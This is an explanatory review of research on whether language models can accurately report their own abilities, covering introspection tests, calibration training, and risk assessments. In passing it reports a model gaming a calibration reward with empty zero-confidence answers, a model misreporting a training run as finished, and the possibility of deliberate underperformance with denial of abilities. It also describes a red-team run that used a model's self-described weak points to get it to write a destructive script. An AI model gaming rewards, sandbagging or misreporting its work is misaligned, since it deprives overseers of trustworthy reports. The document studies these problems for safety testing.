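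Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, because training on choices may also have taught them to report the matching weights. They didn't train a second model on the same choices to see whether it could report the weights too. The weights can be found without introspection, since the researchers calculated the actual ones by applying a standard regression to the models' choices. The self-report needed only ten questions about each decision-maker, compared with 50 decisions for the regression.

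### Explanations that follow changing behaviour

A self-report can also go out of date when later training changes the model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to exam questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". They recorded whether removing the hint changed each answer, and fine-tuned the model to report whether it did. They used the original record throughout, and penalised the model for changing its answers.

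The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although no training example had described that behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether a story was told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on who the user claimed to be. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

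The explanations may reuse the computation that produces the answer. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another, the changes in the model's answer and in its explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty.

The model's explanations also reflected changes in its behaviour caused by other training. In one run, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its behaviour on real ones. It correctly explained 90.5% of its behaviour on the nonsense questions, though it had seen no explanations for them. A version with the same explanation training that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted this behaviour only at chance.

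That version was a near-copy, so it was a better comparison than an unrelated model. But it wasn't given a record of the new behaviour, as Binder and colleagues' model B was. With that record, it might have learned to predict that behaviour as well.

It isn't yet clear when explanations will keep up with behaviour. With randomly corrupted training labels, the effect appeared only if at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. However, the effect also appeared with explanations taken from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's original explanations on only 53% of questions. Using Llama's explanations reduced the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself from 88% to 69%.

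### The sceptical reading

Singh and colleagues argue that success in most of these tests does not establish introspection. Their first requirement is privileged access, meaning that the model could not have produced the report from its input alone. They re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that seemed to meet this requirement. In it, Llama 3.1 8B read sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model examples from each group, and asked it to sort new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance.

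Singh and colleagues found that the model did not need to use its activations to do the task. For one version, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent each word before the model begins to process a sentence. The classifier sorted the sentences at least as well as the model did. In another version, they grouped the sentences by a pattern in the activations that was unrelated to their meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

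They found a similar problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Models were given prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. They then had to predict, from three options, how strongly their activations favoured the learned fact. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only names such as "France" and "Rome" were right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively.

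These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but they do not show that the models lack it. The concept-injection experiments avoid this problem because the input is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues propose self-simulation as an alternative explanation for the results of Binder and colleagues, and accept that it would also involve privileged access.

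Their second requirement, that the model represent its own states as such, is stricter. They point out that a model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls this introspection. By this standard, a model that simulates its reply and reports its second character has not introspected either.

The first requirement has practical consequences. The second matters for theories of what language models are, but much less for anyone who wants to use a self-report. If a model can simulate its own reply and report it accurately, the user gets the information whatever the process is called.

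### When an outsider could do the job

A model's report about itself can be accurate without privileged access. But an outside predictor with the same evidence could then replace it, and Song and colleagues argue that asking the model is in practice no different from using an external evaluator. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen predicted how an edit would affect Llama better than Llama did.

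A second model also has some advantages as a predictor. A tester can choose the most capable model available, train it on a record of the first model's behaviour, and keep it unchanged while developers continue to train the first. The predictor may also avoid the bias that makes assistants more confident in answers presented as their own.

Asking the model for its own report may still take fewer queries, as in the experiment on decision weights, where it took a fifth as many. It may also be the only option when nobody has a record of the model's behaviour, for example just after a new round of training. But a model without privileged access has to base its report on general information about models or people. The report is then most likely to be wrong where post-training has made the model unusual, which is where a tester has most reason to ask.

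Privileged access would help in such cases, but the evidence for it mostly comes from short replies, memorised facts and narrow tasks on which researchers had trained the model to report. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict its success on an hours-long programming task better than a second model trained on the first model's past successes and failures. In such a test, both models would have to make their predictions before the work began.

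## Training models to say which problems they can solve

Yang and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would succeed at a problem before starting work on it. They used exam problems rather than long programming tasks. The model reads a problem and decides whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Without this training, every model they prompted chose to solve more maths problems than it got right. These included versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have replaced.

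An obvious remedy is to record which problems a model can solve and train it to attempt only those. But the model uses the same weights to decide whether to attempt a problem and to solve it, so this training can also change which problems it can solve. Suppose a model can solve 80 problems out of 100 and learns to attempt exactly those 80. If the training also damages its maths, so that it can now solve only 10 of them, it will still attempt all 80 and fail 70, because the record describes what it could solve before training.

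### Labels from five attempts

Yang and colleagues made the record by having the original model attempt each problem five times. They labelled a maths problem "solve" if at least one answer was right. For science questions, they required three right answers, because each question had about ten answer options and a model could be right by luck. They did not update these labels during training.

The researchers tried three kinds of supervised training. In the simplest, the model learned to write only the label. In the second, they told the original model the correct label, asked it to explain why that label was right, and trained it on the explanation followed by the label. The third used explanations that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote as if it were the smaller one. The researchers told both models that they did not need to solve the problem, so the explanations may sound like self-assessment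 without being based on any.

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, earning +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not. The Qwen3 models chose "solve" so consistently that all the responses to a problem often earned the same reward, which gave the training algorithm, GRPO, no training signal. The researchers therefore started these models on problems where 16 responses had included both decisions. For Qwen3-4B, only 183 of the 2,260 maths training problems qualified.

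### Scoring the decision and the ability

After training, the researchers gave each model five new attempts at every test problem and compared its decisions with the new results. Their main measure was macro F1. For each of the two decisions, precision is the share of those decisions that were right, and recall is the share of problems calling for that decision that received it. These combine into

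$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A model that can solve 80% of problems and always chooses "solve" is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.44 because its F1 score for delegating is 0. The model with the stale record would score 1 against its old labels but 0.29 against its current ability.

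The other measure is the share of solving ability retained, which is accuracy after training divided by accuracy before. The table gives both measures for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Maths, macro F1 | Maths ability retained | Science, macro F1 | Science ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Labels only | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.31 | 20.7% |
| Labels with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0% | 0.60 | 86.9% |
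| Labels with a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96.4% | 0.64 | 87.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.64 | 101.9% |

Training on labels alone made the model worse at judging which problems it could solve and left it with little ability to solve them. In the science run, the labels became outdated as training continued, and the model's decisions matched the original labels more closely but its current ability less closely. Its accuracy at solving problems collapsed after the first pass through the data.

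Supervised training did much less damage when it included explanations, but the model still often chose the wrong problems. On maths, only 79.0% of decisions about which problems to attempt were right in the version trained on the larger model's explanations, compared with 87.8% after reinforcement learning. The totals alone make this version look almost perfectly calibrated, because it attempted 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%.

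The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs, which could explain some of the damage. Yang and colleagues therefore tried gentler supervised training on two of the models, including lower learning rates, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a mixture of self-assessment and ordinary problem-solving. For Qwen3-4B, the mixture worked best on maths. It retained all of the model's ability and scored 0.75, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs. On science, reinforcement learning scored 0.67 and the best supervised version scored 0.65, but that version lost 11% of its solving ability. Zeng and colleagues also found reinforcement learning less harmful than supervised training when they taught models to predict their own behaviour.

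Another way to avoid stale labels is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier on its activations. This cannot affect the model's ability, but for Qwen3-4B the classifier scored only 0.71 on maths and 0.56 on science.

An unchanged average could hide gains on some problems and losses on others, so the researchers also compared individual problems before and after reinforcement learning. On average, 4.5% of the labels changed, less than the roughly 5.4% that would differ between two sets of five attempts by an unchanged model. There was therefore no sign that the training had changed which problems the models could solve.

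### Six models and weaker results on science

The study trained four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion. Newer releases have replaced all of them. Reinforcement learning gave macro F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.89 on maths and 0.57 to 0.69 on science, and every model retained at least 98.8% of its ability. After training on labels alone, the models retained an average of 33.7% of their ability on maths and 19.9% on science. On maths, however, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B retained 89% and 84%, and their macro F1 scores were within 0.02 of those from reinforcement learning.

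On science, reinforcement learning was not always the best method. Qwen3-14B scored 0.57 with it and about 0.60 with either kind of explanation. The researchers also tried a much simpler method on two models. They sampled five answers to each question and used the level of agreement to decide whether to delegate. On science, this scored 0.75 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.64 for the trained decision, and 0.76 for OLMo 2 7B, compared with 0.69. However, the model has to answer five times before deciding, whereas the trained Qwen3-4B wrote about 185 tokens. On maths, the trained decision was better in both models, though only slightly in Qwen3-4B (0.80 against 0.78).

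### Recognising hard problems and recognising one's own limits

The maths problems came from three sources, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult competition. A model could score well just by delegating competition problems. To measure this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each source, keeping the number of delegated problems the same. Qwen3-4B would still have scored 0.70 on average. About two-thirds of its improvement from 0.51 to 0.80 could therefore come from telling the sources apart, while the rest requires distinguishing between problems from the same source. For all six models, the real decisions scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the shuffled ones.

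Decisions about which problems to attempt also transferred to new material, but unevenly. Qwen3-4B trained on science scored 0.78 on maths, almost as high as the version trained on maths. The maths-trained version scored only 0.51 on science. On Omni-MATH, a new set of maths problems with difficulty ratings, the maths-trained version attempted 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest.

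The test furthest from the training subjects used 722 Python problems. Qwen3-4B's macro F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.57 after training on maths and to 0.63 after training on science, and it could still solve about 68% of the problems. But it remained overconfident, attempting 92% of them after maths training and 89% after science training. In one group of medium-difficulty problems, the maths-trained version attempted 80% and solved 32%.

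The researchers checked whether the Qwen3 models' decisions reflected each model's own ability by comparing them with the success rates of OLMoE, a model from another developer. The decisions still correlated with the models' own success after controlling for OLMoE's success on each coding problem (0.22 to 0.32), so the models had learned more than which problems are hard for OLMoE. The correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the models' own.

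This is weaker evidence of privileged access than a comparison with a near-copy, or with a second model trained on the same labels. When the researchers swapped decisions between Qwen3 models of different sizes, a model's own decisions were not always the best fit. Qwen3-4B could solve 81.8% of the problems. Its own trained version chose to attempt 89.1%, while the version trained for Qwen3-1.7B chose 78.5%, which was closer. These figures are only overall shares, so they don't show which version chose the right problems.

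### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues avoid stale labels by checking the answer the model has just given. Their reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the model's stated confidence in it. The target for q therefore changes as the model's ability does. However, the model has to answer first, so a user can use the stated confidence to spot a bad answer but not to avoid generating one.

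Training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with this reward produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. Discrimination (AUROC) rose from 0.47 to 0.67, and accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9%. These gains are similar in kind to the earlier ones on HotpotQA. Other models improved by different amounts. On HotpotQA, the reward lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

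The model also had to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, and this alone could have produced the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the new reward separately on HotpotQA. Asking an ordinarily trained model to write the analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the new reward but told to skip the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

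On unfamiliar material, the model's confidence was better calibrated than after ordinary training but still unreliable. The model trained on HotpotQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 over six other datasets, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

In one comparison, the researchers rewarded calibration but not correctness, and accuracy fell to zero. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers and assign them zero confidence, which earns a perfect calibration score. Applying the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer, prevented this.

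Yang and colleagues' fixed labels offer some protection against the same problem. Their reward depends on what the original model could do, so the trained model can't increase it by failing. If they had updated the labels during training, a model that solved nothing and delegated everything could in principle have earned full reward.

A model's accuracy can drop without the model losing an ability. Damani and colleagues gave one maths-trained model a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that round. They found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. A different prompt might also recover some of the ability that Yang and colleagues' label-only models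 seemed to lose.

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the base model to predict whether an ordinarily trained model's answers were right, and compared it with a model trained to state its own confidence. On maths, the separate predictor was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On HotpotQA, the two were close, with 0.66 for the predictor and 0.69 for the model's own confidence. The model's own confidence did better on unfamiliar datasets (0.68 against 0.58 after training on HotpotQA). Because the predictor assessed a different model's answers, the comparison does not isolate the value of self-knowledge, but it shows that a predictor trained on past answers can do better than self-reports.

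### An existing signal and its limits

Such training could give a model new information about its ability or teach it to report information it already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues for the second explanation. The study compared the confidence Llama 3.1 8B stated on a question with its uncertainty over the answer options when it answered that question separately. The two already matched better than chance in the pre-trained model, and the match improved after instruction tuning and again after further fine-tuning.

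The most telling result came from training the model only on decisions to answer or delegate, in a Delegate Game like Ackerman's. This also improved its stated confidence, though the training data contained no confidence ratings. That improvement would be harder to explain if the model had learned only a habit of delegating certain questions. Altering the relevant activation patterns also changed the model's stated confidence while leaving its accuracy mostly intact.

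The finding that instruction tuning helped is consistent with the evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, because a model's confidence can follow its uncertainty more closely and still be too high. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the idea that models contain information they don't use when they state their confidence. In all three domains it tested, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations gave better confidence estimates than the model's own statements.

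But a model's uncertainty gives no warning when the model is certain and wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested how much this matters by training ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The predictions used a separate set of added weights because the training left the adapted model unable to answer questions. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated a number. Part of that difference may come from reading the trained models' predictions from their activations instead of asking for them in words.

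The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probability is on one option. For a question with M options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is only 0.01.

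The models' predictions of success followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they more closely followed consistency, meaning how reliably a model gave the same answer. On medical questions about new topics, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it often predicted success on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and transferred between subjects, while accuracy tracking came later and did not transfer far. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results.

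Huang and colleagues found that assistants gave some wrong answers with near certainty and usually repeated them when they answered again. A model trained to report whether it can solve a problem based on how consistent its answers are would therefore miss most of these errors.

Whether a model learns to report its uncertainty can also depend on small training choices. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered version failed, and the training worked only after the researchers removed a filter on the training data. They caution that success would not show that the model's underlying self-knowledge had changed.

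### Larger models and tasks without an answer key

It is uncertain whether these results extend to today's leading models, which are far larger. Within the Qwen3 family, the scores from reinforcement learning fell as the models grew, from 0.80 to 0.75 on maths and from 0.67 to 0.57 on science. One possible reason is that stronger models fail less often and give more consistent answers, so the same problems produce fewer useful training examples. Training on harder problems might help larger models, but Yang and colleagues used the same problems for every model size.

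The meaning of the report also depends on how many attempts the label allows. Qwen3-4B's macro F1 on maths stayed at about 0.8 when the researchers varied the number of attempts and the number of right answers required, so the training method does not depend on one labelling rule. But a model trained on one rule can mislead someone who needs another. With five attempts, a task that a model completes 1% of the time will get the label "delegate" in about 95% of cases, but someone who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

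To decide whether to hand over a problem, a model needs to predict whether the larger model would solve it, as well as whether it would fail itself. In an experiment on science problems with Qwen3-1.7B and the larger Qwen3-32B, the small model's answers were wrong 49.1% of the time. Perfect delegation could have raised accuracy by only 29.9 percentage points, because the larger model also failed on the rest. Yang and colleagues got better decisions by rewarding the expected result of each choice, minus a penalty for using the larger model.

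All the main experiments relied on automatic checks of short answers. Labelling the maths training set took 11,300 attempts, which would be very expensive if each attempt lasted several hours. For open-ended work such as a research plan, developers would also need a definition of success that graders could apply consistently. Using a reward model as the grader could bring back the preference for confident answers that the training is meant to correct.

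Developers may be unable to let a model attempt dangerous tasks. They would then need harmless substitutes with checkable results, and evidence that self-reports trained on the substitutes remain accurate on tasks left out of training. The results on output consistency suggest that the substitutes would have to resemble the real tasks closely. Developers would also need to check the held-out tasks individually, because an average score could hide a few that the model confidently says it cannot do but can. They would have to repeat the attempts after every round of training, since each round can make the labels outdated again.

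## Whether self-reports can serve risk assessment and capability testing

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it can do dangerous tasks, including tasks that no test covers. Asking the model would take much less effort than building new tests. Anthropic's published assessments from 2026 show what the company relied on instead when it judged whether its models could automate research.

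### Staff opinions instead of the model's

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation as very low. Anthropic's tests gave this conclusion little support, because Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the score at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that a model had the ability of an entry-level researcher.

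Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, with better tools, had more than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the risk report, none thought so. Anthropic did not list the model's own account of its abilities as evidence for its conclusion.

According to the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on this survey because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. METR thought the survey was too weak for that purpose. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have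 encouraged low answers.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly gave the lower answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

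METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If it had seen only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The survey asked people about a model, but asking the model about itself could go wrong in the same ways. "Unlikely" is just as vague when a model writes it. A tester who asks the model to reconsider only when it claims a dangerous ability will also end up with too many denials. Even an accurate answer may be to the wrong question, since, as METR pointed out, a model could greatly speed up AI research without being able to automate all of it.

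Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports another staff survey. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Its main evidence was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, based on conversations with staff and on how research at the company was going.

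For the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic used Claude to search internal problem reports for examples of the new model's failures and summarise them, and people then checked the results. In one example, Mythos Preview mistook the target number of tokens for the number processed so far and reported that a training run had finished. This method relies on records of what the model did, so it doesn't depend on the model knowing its own limits.

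Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists the types of evidence behind its capability judgements as automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people, red teaming by outside experts, and assessments by other organisations. The list does not include self-reports. Anthropic does use self-reports when it assesses model welfare, for example by interviewing a model about its circumstances. The most frequent concern in Opus 5's self-reports was their reliability, and they often included the statement that the model could not introspect reliably.

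This doubt is itself a self-report, so it can't settle whether Opus 5's other reports are reliable. Post-training could have produced the doubt whether or not it is true, just as it can teach models to deny having internal states. The doubt is also too general to show a tester which reports to distrust. Another Anthropic finding is more useful for that. In a surprising number of cases, Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure about.

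These documents come from a single company, so they do not show whether other developers or government testers use self-reports. Anthropic is still short of informative tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability. Developers without informative tests have to rely more on judgement, and they may be more tempted to use a model's own account of its abilities.

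### Why the direction of the error matters

Testers who rely on a model's self-reports waste time testing for abilities it reports but lacks. They may also never test for an ability the model wrongly reports lacking, and so may miss a danger.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 200 tasks, or 30%. Before running any tests, testers ask the model whether it can solve each one. The developer then trains the model further, which leaves its abilities unchanged but makes it deny more of them.

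| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "no" to a task it can solve | 6 | 36 |
| Answers "no" to a task it cannot solve | 56 | 112 |
| Answers "yes" to a task it can solve | 54 | 24 |
| Answers "yes" to a task it cannot solve | 84 | 28 |
| Chance that it can solve a task after "no" | 10% | 24% |
| Chance that it can solve a task after "yes" | 39% | 46% |
| Correct answers | 55% | 68% |

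Before training, a "no" from the model lowers the chance that it can solve a task from 30% to 10%, but after training it lowers the chance only to 24%. Yet the share of correct self-reports rises from 55% to 68%, because the model can't solve most of the tasks and now correctly says so for more of them. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that training had improved the self-reports, even though the number of tasks the model can solve but says it can't had risen from 6 to 36.

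The value of a "no" depends on how often the model denies abilities it has and how often it denies abilities it lacks:

$$\frac{P(\text{can}\mid\text{no})}{P(\text{cannot}\mid\text{no})}=\frac{P(\text{can})}{P(\text{cannot})}\times\frac{P(\text{no}\mid\text{can})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{cannot})}$$

The last fraction is 0.10/0.40 before training, so a "no" cuts the odds to a quarter of their previous value. After training it is 0.60/0.80, so a "no" cuts them only to three-quarters. The fraction is about 0.89 for the post-trained Gemma 3 27B's denials of injected concepts.

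Asking a model again whether it has an ability may not help, because if it denies the ability for the same reason every time, the repeated denials add no evidence to the first.

A model can underreport some of its abilities even if it is overconfident on average. Before training, the model in the example answers "yes" to 138 tasks and can solve only 60, yet it answers "no" to 6 that it can solve. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured on coding tasks therefore does not guarantee that a model will report everything it can do.

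### What past results can correct

Testers can adjust a model's new reports if they have a record of how accurate its earlier ones were. This is called recalibration. In the example, they could read each "no" from the original model as a 10% chance of success and each "yes" as a 39% chance.

In July 2025, Barkan and colleagues published a model of an AI deciding which contracts to accept. If half the contracts were solvable, GPT-4.1 would earn only a fifth of the profit possible with perfect self-knowledge, even if past results were used to choose the best threshold for accepting them. At that threshold, it would accept solvable contracts only about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones. A record of its average errors can't be used to identify which of the accepted contracts will fail.

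Even a fifth may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same results they used to calculate the profit. The best threshold for new tasks might be different.

The gain also disappears if the mix of tasks changes much. Suppose that after recalibration a model accepts 60% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones. With a share f of the contracts solvable and a dollar at stake each way, it earns on average

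$$0.6f-0.4(1-f)=f-0.4$$

This is better than declining everything only if f is above 40%. Accepting everything earns 2f − 1, which is higher once f passes 60%. Outside the range from 40% to 60%, either accepting or declining everything, without using the model's estimates, does at least as well as this threshold. A different threshold might extend the range somewhat, but not to very uneven mixes. Weak estimates help least with such mixes, and dangerous abilities may be rare among the tasks that testers try.

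Further training can make a record misleading. Suppose testers apply the old record to the retrained model in the 200-task example. The model answers "no" 148 times. At the old rate of about 10%, the testers would expect 14 hidden abilities among those tasks, but there are 36.

Better calibration also creates a safety risk. Barkan and colleagues presented the contracts as a model of how an AI agent might acquire money or other resources, and overconfidence limits how much it can acquire. Llama 3 70B, the least capable model they tested, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the others. But overconfidence is not a dependable safeguard. A person misusing a model could recalibrate its estimates from past results, and the researchers suggest that future models may learn about their own overconfidence from studies like this one in their training data.

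### Whether self-reports help testers improve a prompt

Self-reports don't need to be as accurate for elicitation as for risk assessment. A wrong report can still be useful if it gives the tester an idea worth trying and the tester checks the result. In an appendix to their study of self-prediction, Zeng and colleagues measured whether self-reports are useful in this way.

In one experiment, a model scored chatbot replies from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its original instructions were poorly written. They made conflicting demands, such as being thorough and being brief, and described a helpful reply even when the model was supposed to be scoring a different quality. Claude Opus 4.6 then improved the instructions over five rounds.

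In each round, the model scored ten replies. Opus 4.6 then revised the instructions using either the model's scores alongside the correct ones or the model's explanation of how it had reached its scores. After the fifth round, the researchers tested the final instructions on 75 new replies. They measured the average squared difference between the model's scores and human scores (lower is better).

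The first tests used six models with no training in self-prediction: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 4.5. Newer models have replaced all six. For all six, Opus 4.6 wrote better instructions from the model's results than from its self-reports. The models often reported conflicts in the instructions that had not affected their scores, and Opus 4.6 then fixed the wrong problem.

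Training the three open models to predict their own behaviour seemed to reverse this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zeng and colleagues trained 13 versions of each model and highlighted the one in which self-reports had the largest advantage over results. Even if training had no effect and either kind of feedback were equally likely to do better in each version, self-reports would almost certainly do better in at least one of the 13. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing because self-reports also did better on average across its 13 versions.

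The researchers describe one case in detail, in which GPT-OSS-20B scored replies for verbosity.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Error with self-reports | Error with results |
|---|---|---|
| No training in self-prediction | 0.813 | 0.427 |
| Trained to predict its own output | 0.613 | 2.800 |

With training, the error with self-reports fell from 0.813 to 0.613. But most of their advantage over results came from a sharp rise in the error with results, and the untrained model with results still had the lowest error of all. This is a single run on one quality, so it illustrates how the advantage can arise but not how large it usually is.

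The trained model's reports were useful when they named a simple habit that Opus 4.6 could correct. In one round, the model reported scoring a reply 3 or 4 whenever the reply had more than three sentences. Opus 4.6 later told the model to use those scores only if it could point to repeated information. Another report had the scoring scale backwards, and Opus 4.6 rejected that report after comparing it with the examples. The model had seen the correct scores before it wrote its reports, so the reports may have helped partly by summarising its errors rather than by revealing how it made decisions.

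Zeng and colleagues also tried self-reports in red teaming, where a tester looks for ways to make a model misbehave. In one scenario, a data file contained a destructive command. Before the test, the model described the kinds of pressure that might make it go too far, such as urgency and repeated demands. An AI tester read this description, applied that pressure, and got the model to write a script that would run the command. The model scored 9 for concerning behaviour, compared with 2 when the tester had no self-report.

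The model in that run had been trained to propose changes to a prompt that would alter its answer. In the same scenario, the original model scored 1 with or without a self-report, and the failure it had predicted did not happen. Training in self-prediction also had a side effect, raising GPT-OSS-20B's average scores for concerning behaviour even when the tester had no self-report.

Zeng and colleagues conclude from both sets of tests that self-reports can supply useful hypotheses, but that the effects are small and depend on the setting. They warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none, and that a model's description of its own weak points would also help an attacker.

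### A cheap pointer to what to test

Self-reports are most useful for deciding what to test first. In the 200-task example, testing the 138 tasks that the original model reports it can solve would reveal 54 of its 60 abilities, compared with about 41 for 138 tasks chosen at random. Even after training has made the model deny more abilities, testing the 52 tasks it reports it can solve would reveal 24 abilities, compared with about 16 for 52 tasks chosen at random.

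When testers use a model's self-reports to decide what to test, errors do fairly little harm. A false claim leads to one failed test, and the tester learns from the result whether the claim was true. Testers can also get ideas from a self-report, such as a task they had not thought of or a tool the model would need. If a test would be too dangerous or too expensive to run, a claim of ability is still a reason for caution.

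But a test list based only on the model's claims will miss any ability it denies, so testers should also try a random sample of the denied tasks. If they tried 20 of the 62 tasks that the original model denies, they would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 6 hidden abilities. Sampling is a good way to discover that a model's denials are unreliable, but it may still miss a single important ability. If only one of the 62 tasks were solvable, a sample of 20 would include it 32% of the time.

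Self-reports are also worth using only if they predict performance better than other simple methods. A tester could instead rank tasks by apparent difficulty, or ask a second model that has been given the first one's past results. In several experiments on self-prediction, another model's predictions were at least as good as the model's own.

### Why a denial should not count as evidence of safety

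A denial from a well-tested model is some evidence that it lacks the ability. If the original model in the example denied being able to solve only 1% of the tasks it could solve, instead of 10%, a "no" would lower the chance that it could solve a task from 30% to about 1%. In principle, a developer could train a model to be this reliable and then cite its denials in a risk report.

To show that a model is this reliable, testers would need about 300 solvable tasks with no false denials. That would make them 95% confident that the model denies less than 1% of its abilities, because a model that denies 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no false denials on 300 such tasks. They would also need new tests after each round of training.

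The result would apply only to tasks like the ones tested. For the most dangerous abilities, those tasks may have to be harmless substitutes. This makes a model's denial that it has such an ability hardest to check in the cases where a developer would most want to rely on it.

Risk assessments also cover what other people could get a model to do. Anthropic's survey covered Opus 4.6 with three months of improvements to its tools, and METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge its upper limits. Models also have difficulty judging their own upper limits. A model may correctly report that it can't complete a task with its current tools, although it could with better software, more attempts or some fine-tuning.

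Besides making honest errors about its abilities, a model could deliberately underperform in a test and deny the ability when asked.

A developer can therefore add a test or precaution because of a self-report, but should not drop one for that reason. For example, if a model reports that it can carry out a cyberattack, testers should check, and if it reports that it cannot, they should still run the tests they had planned.
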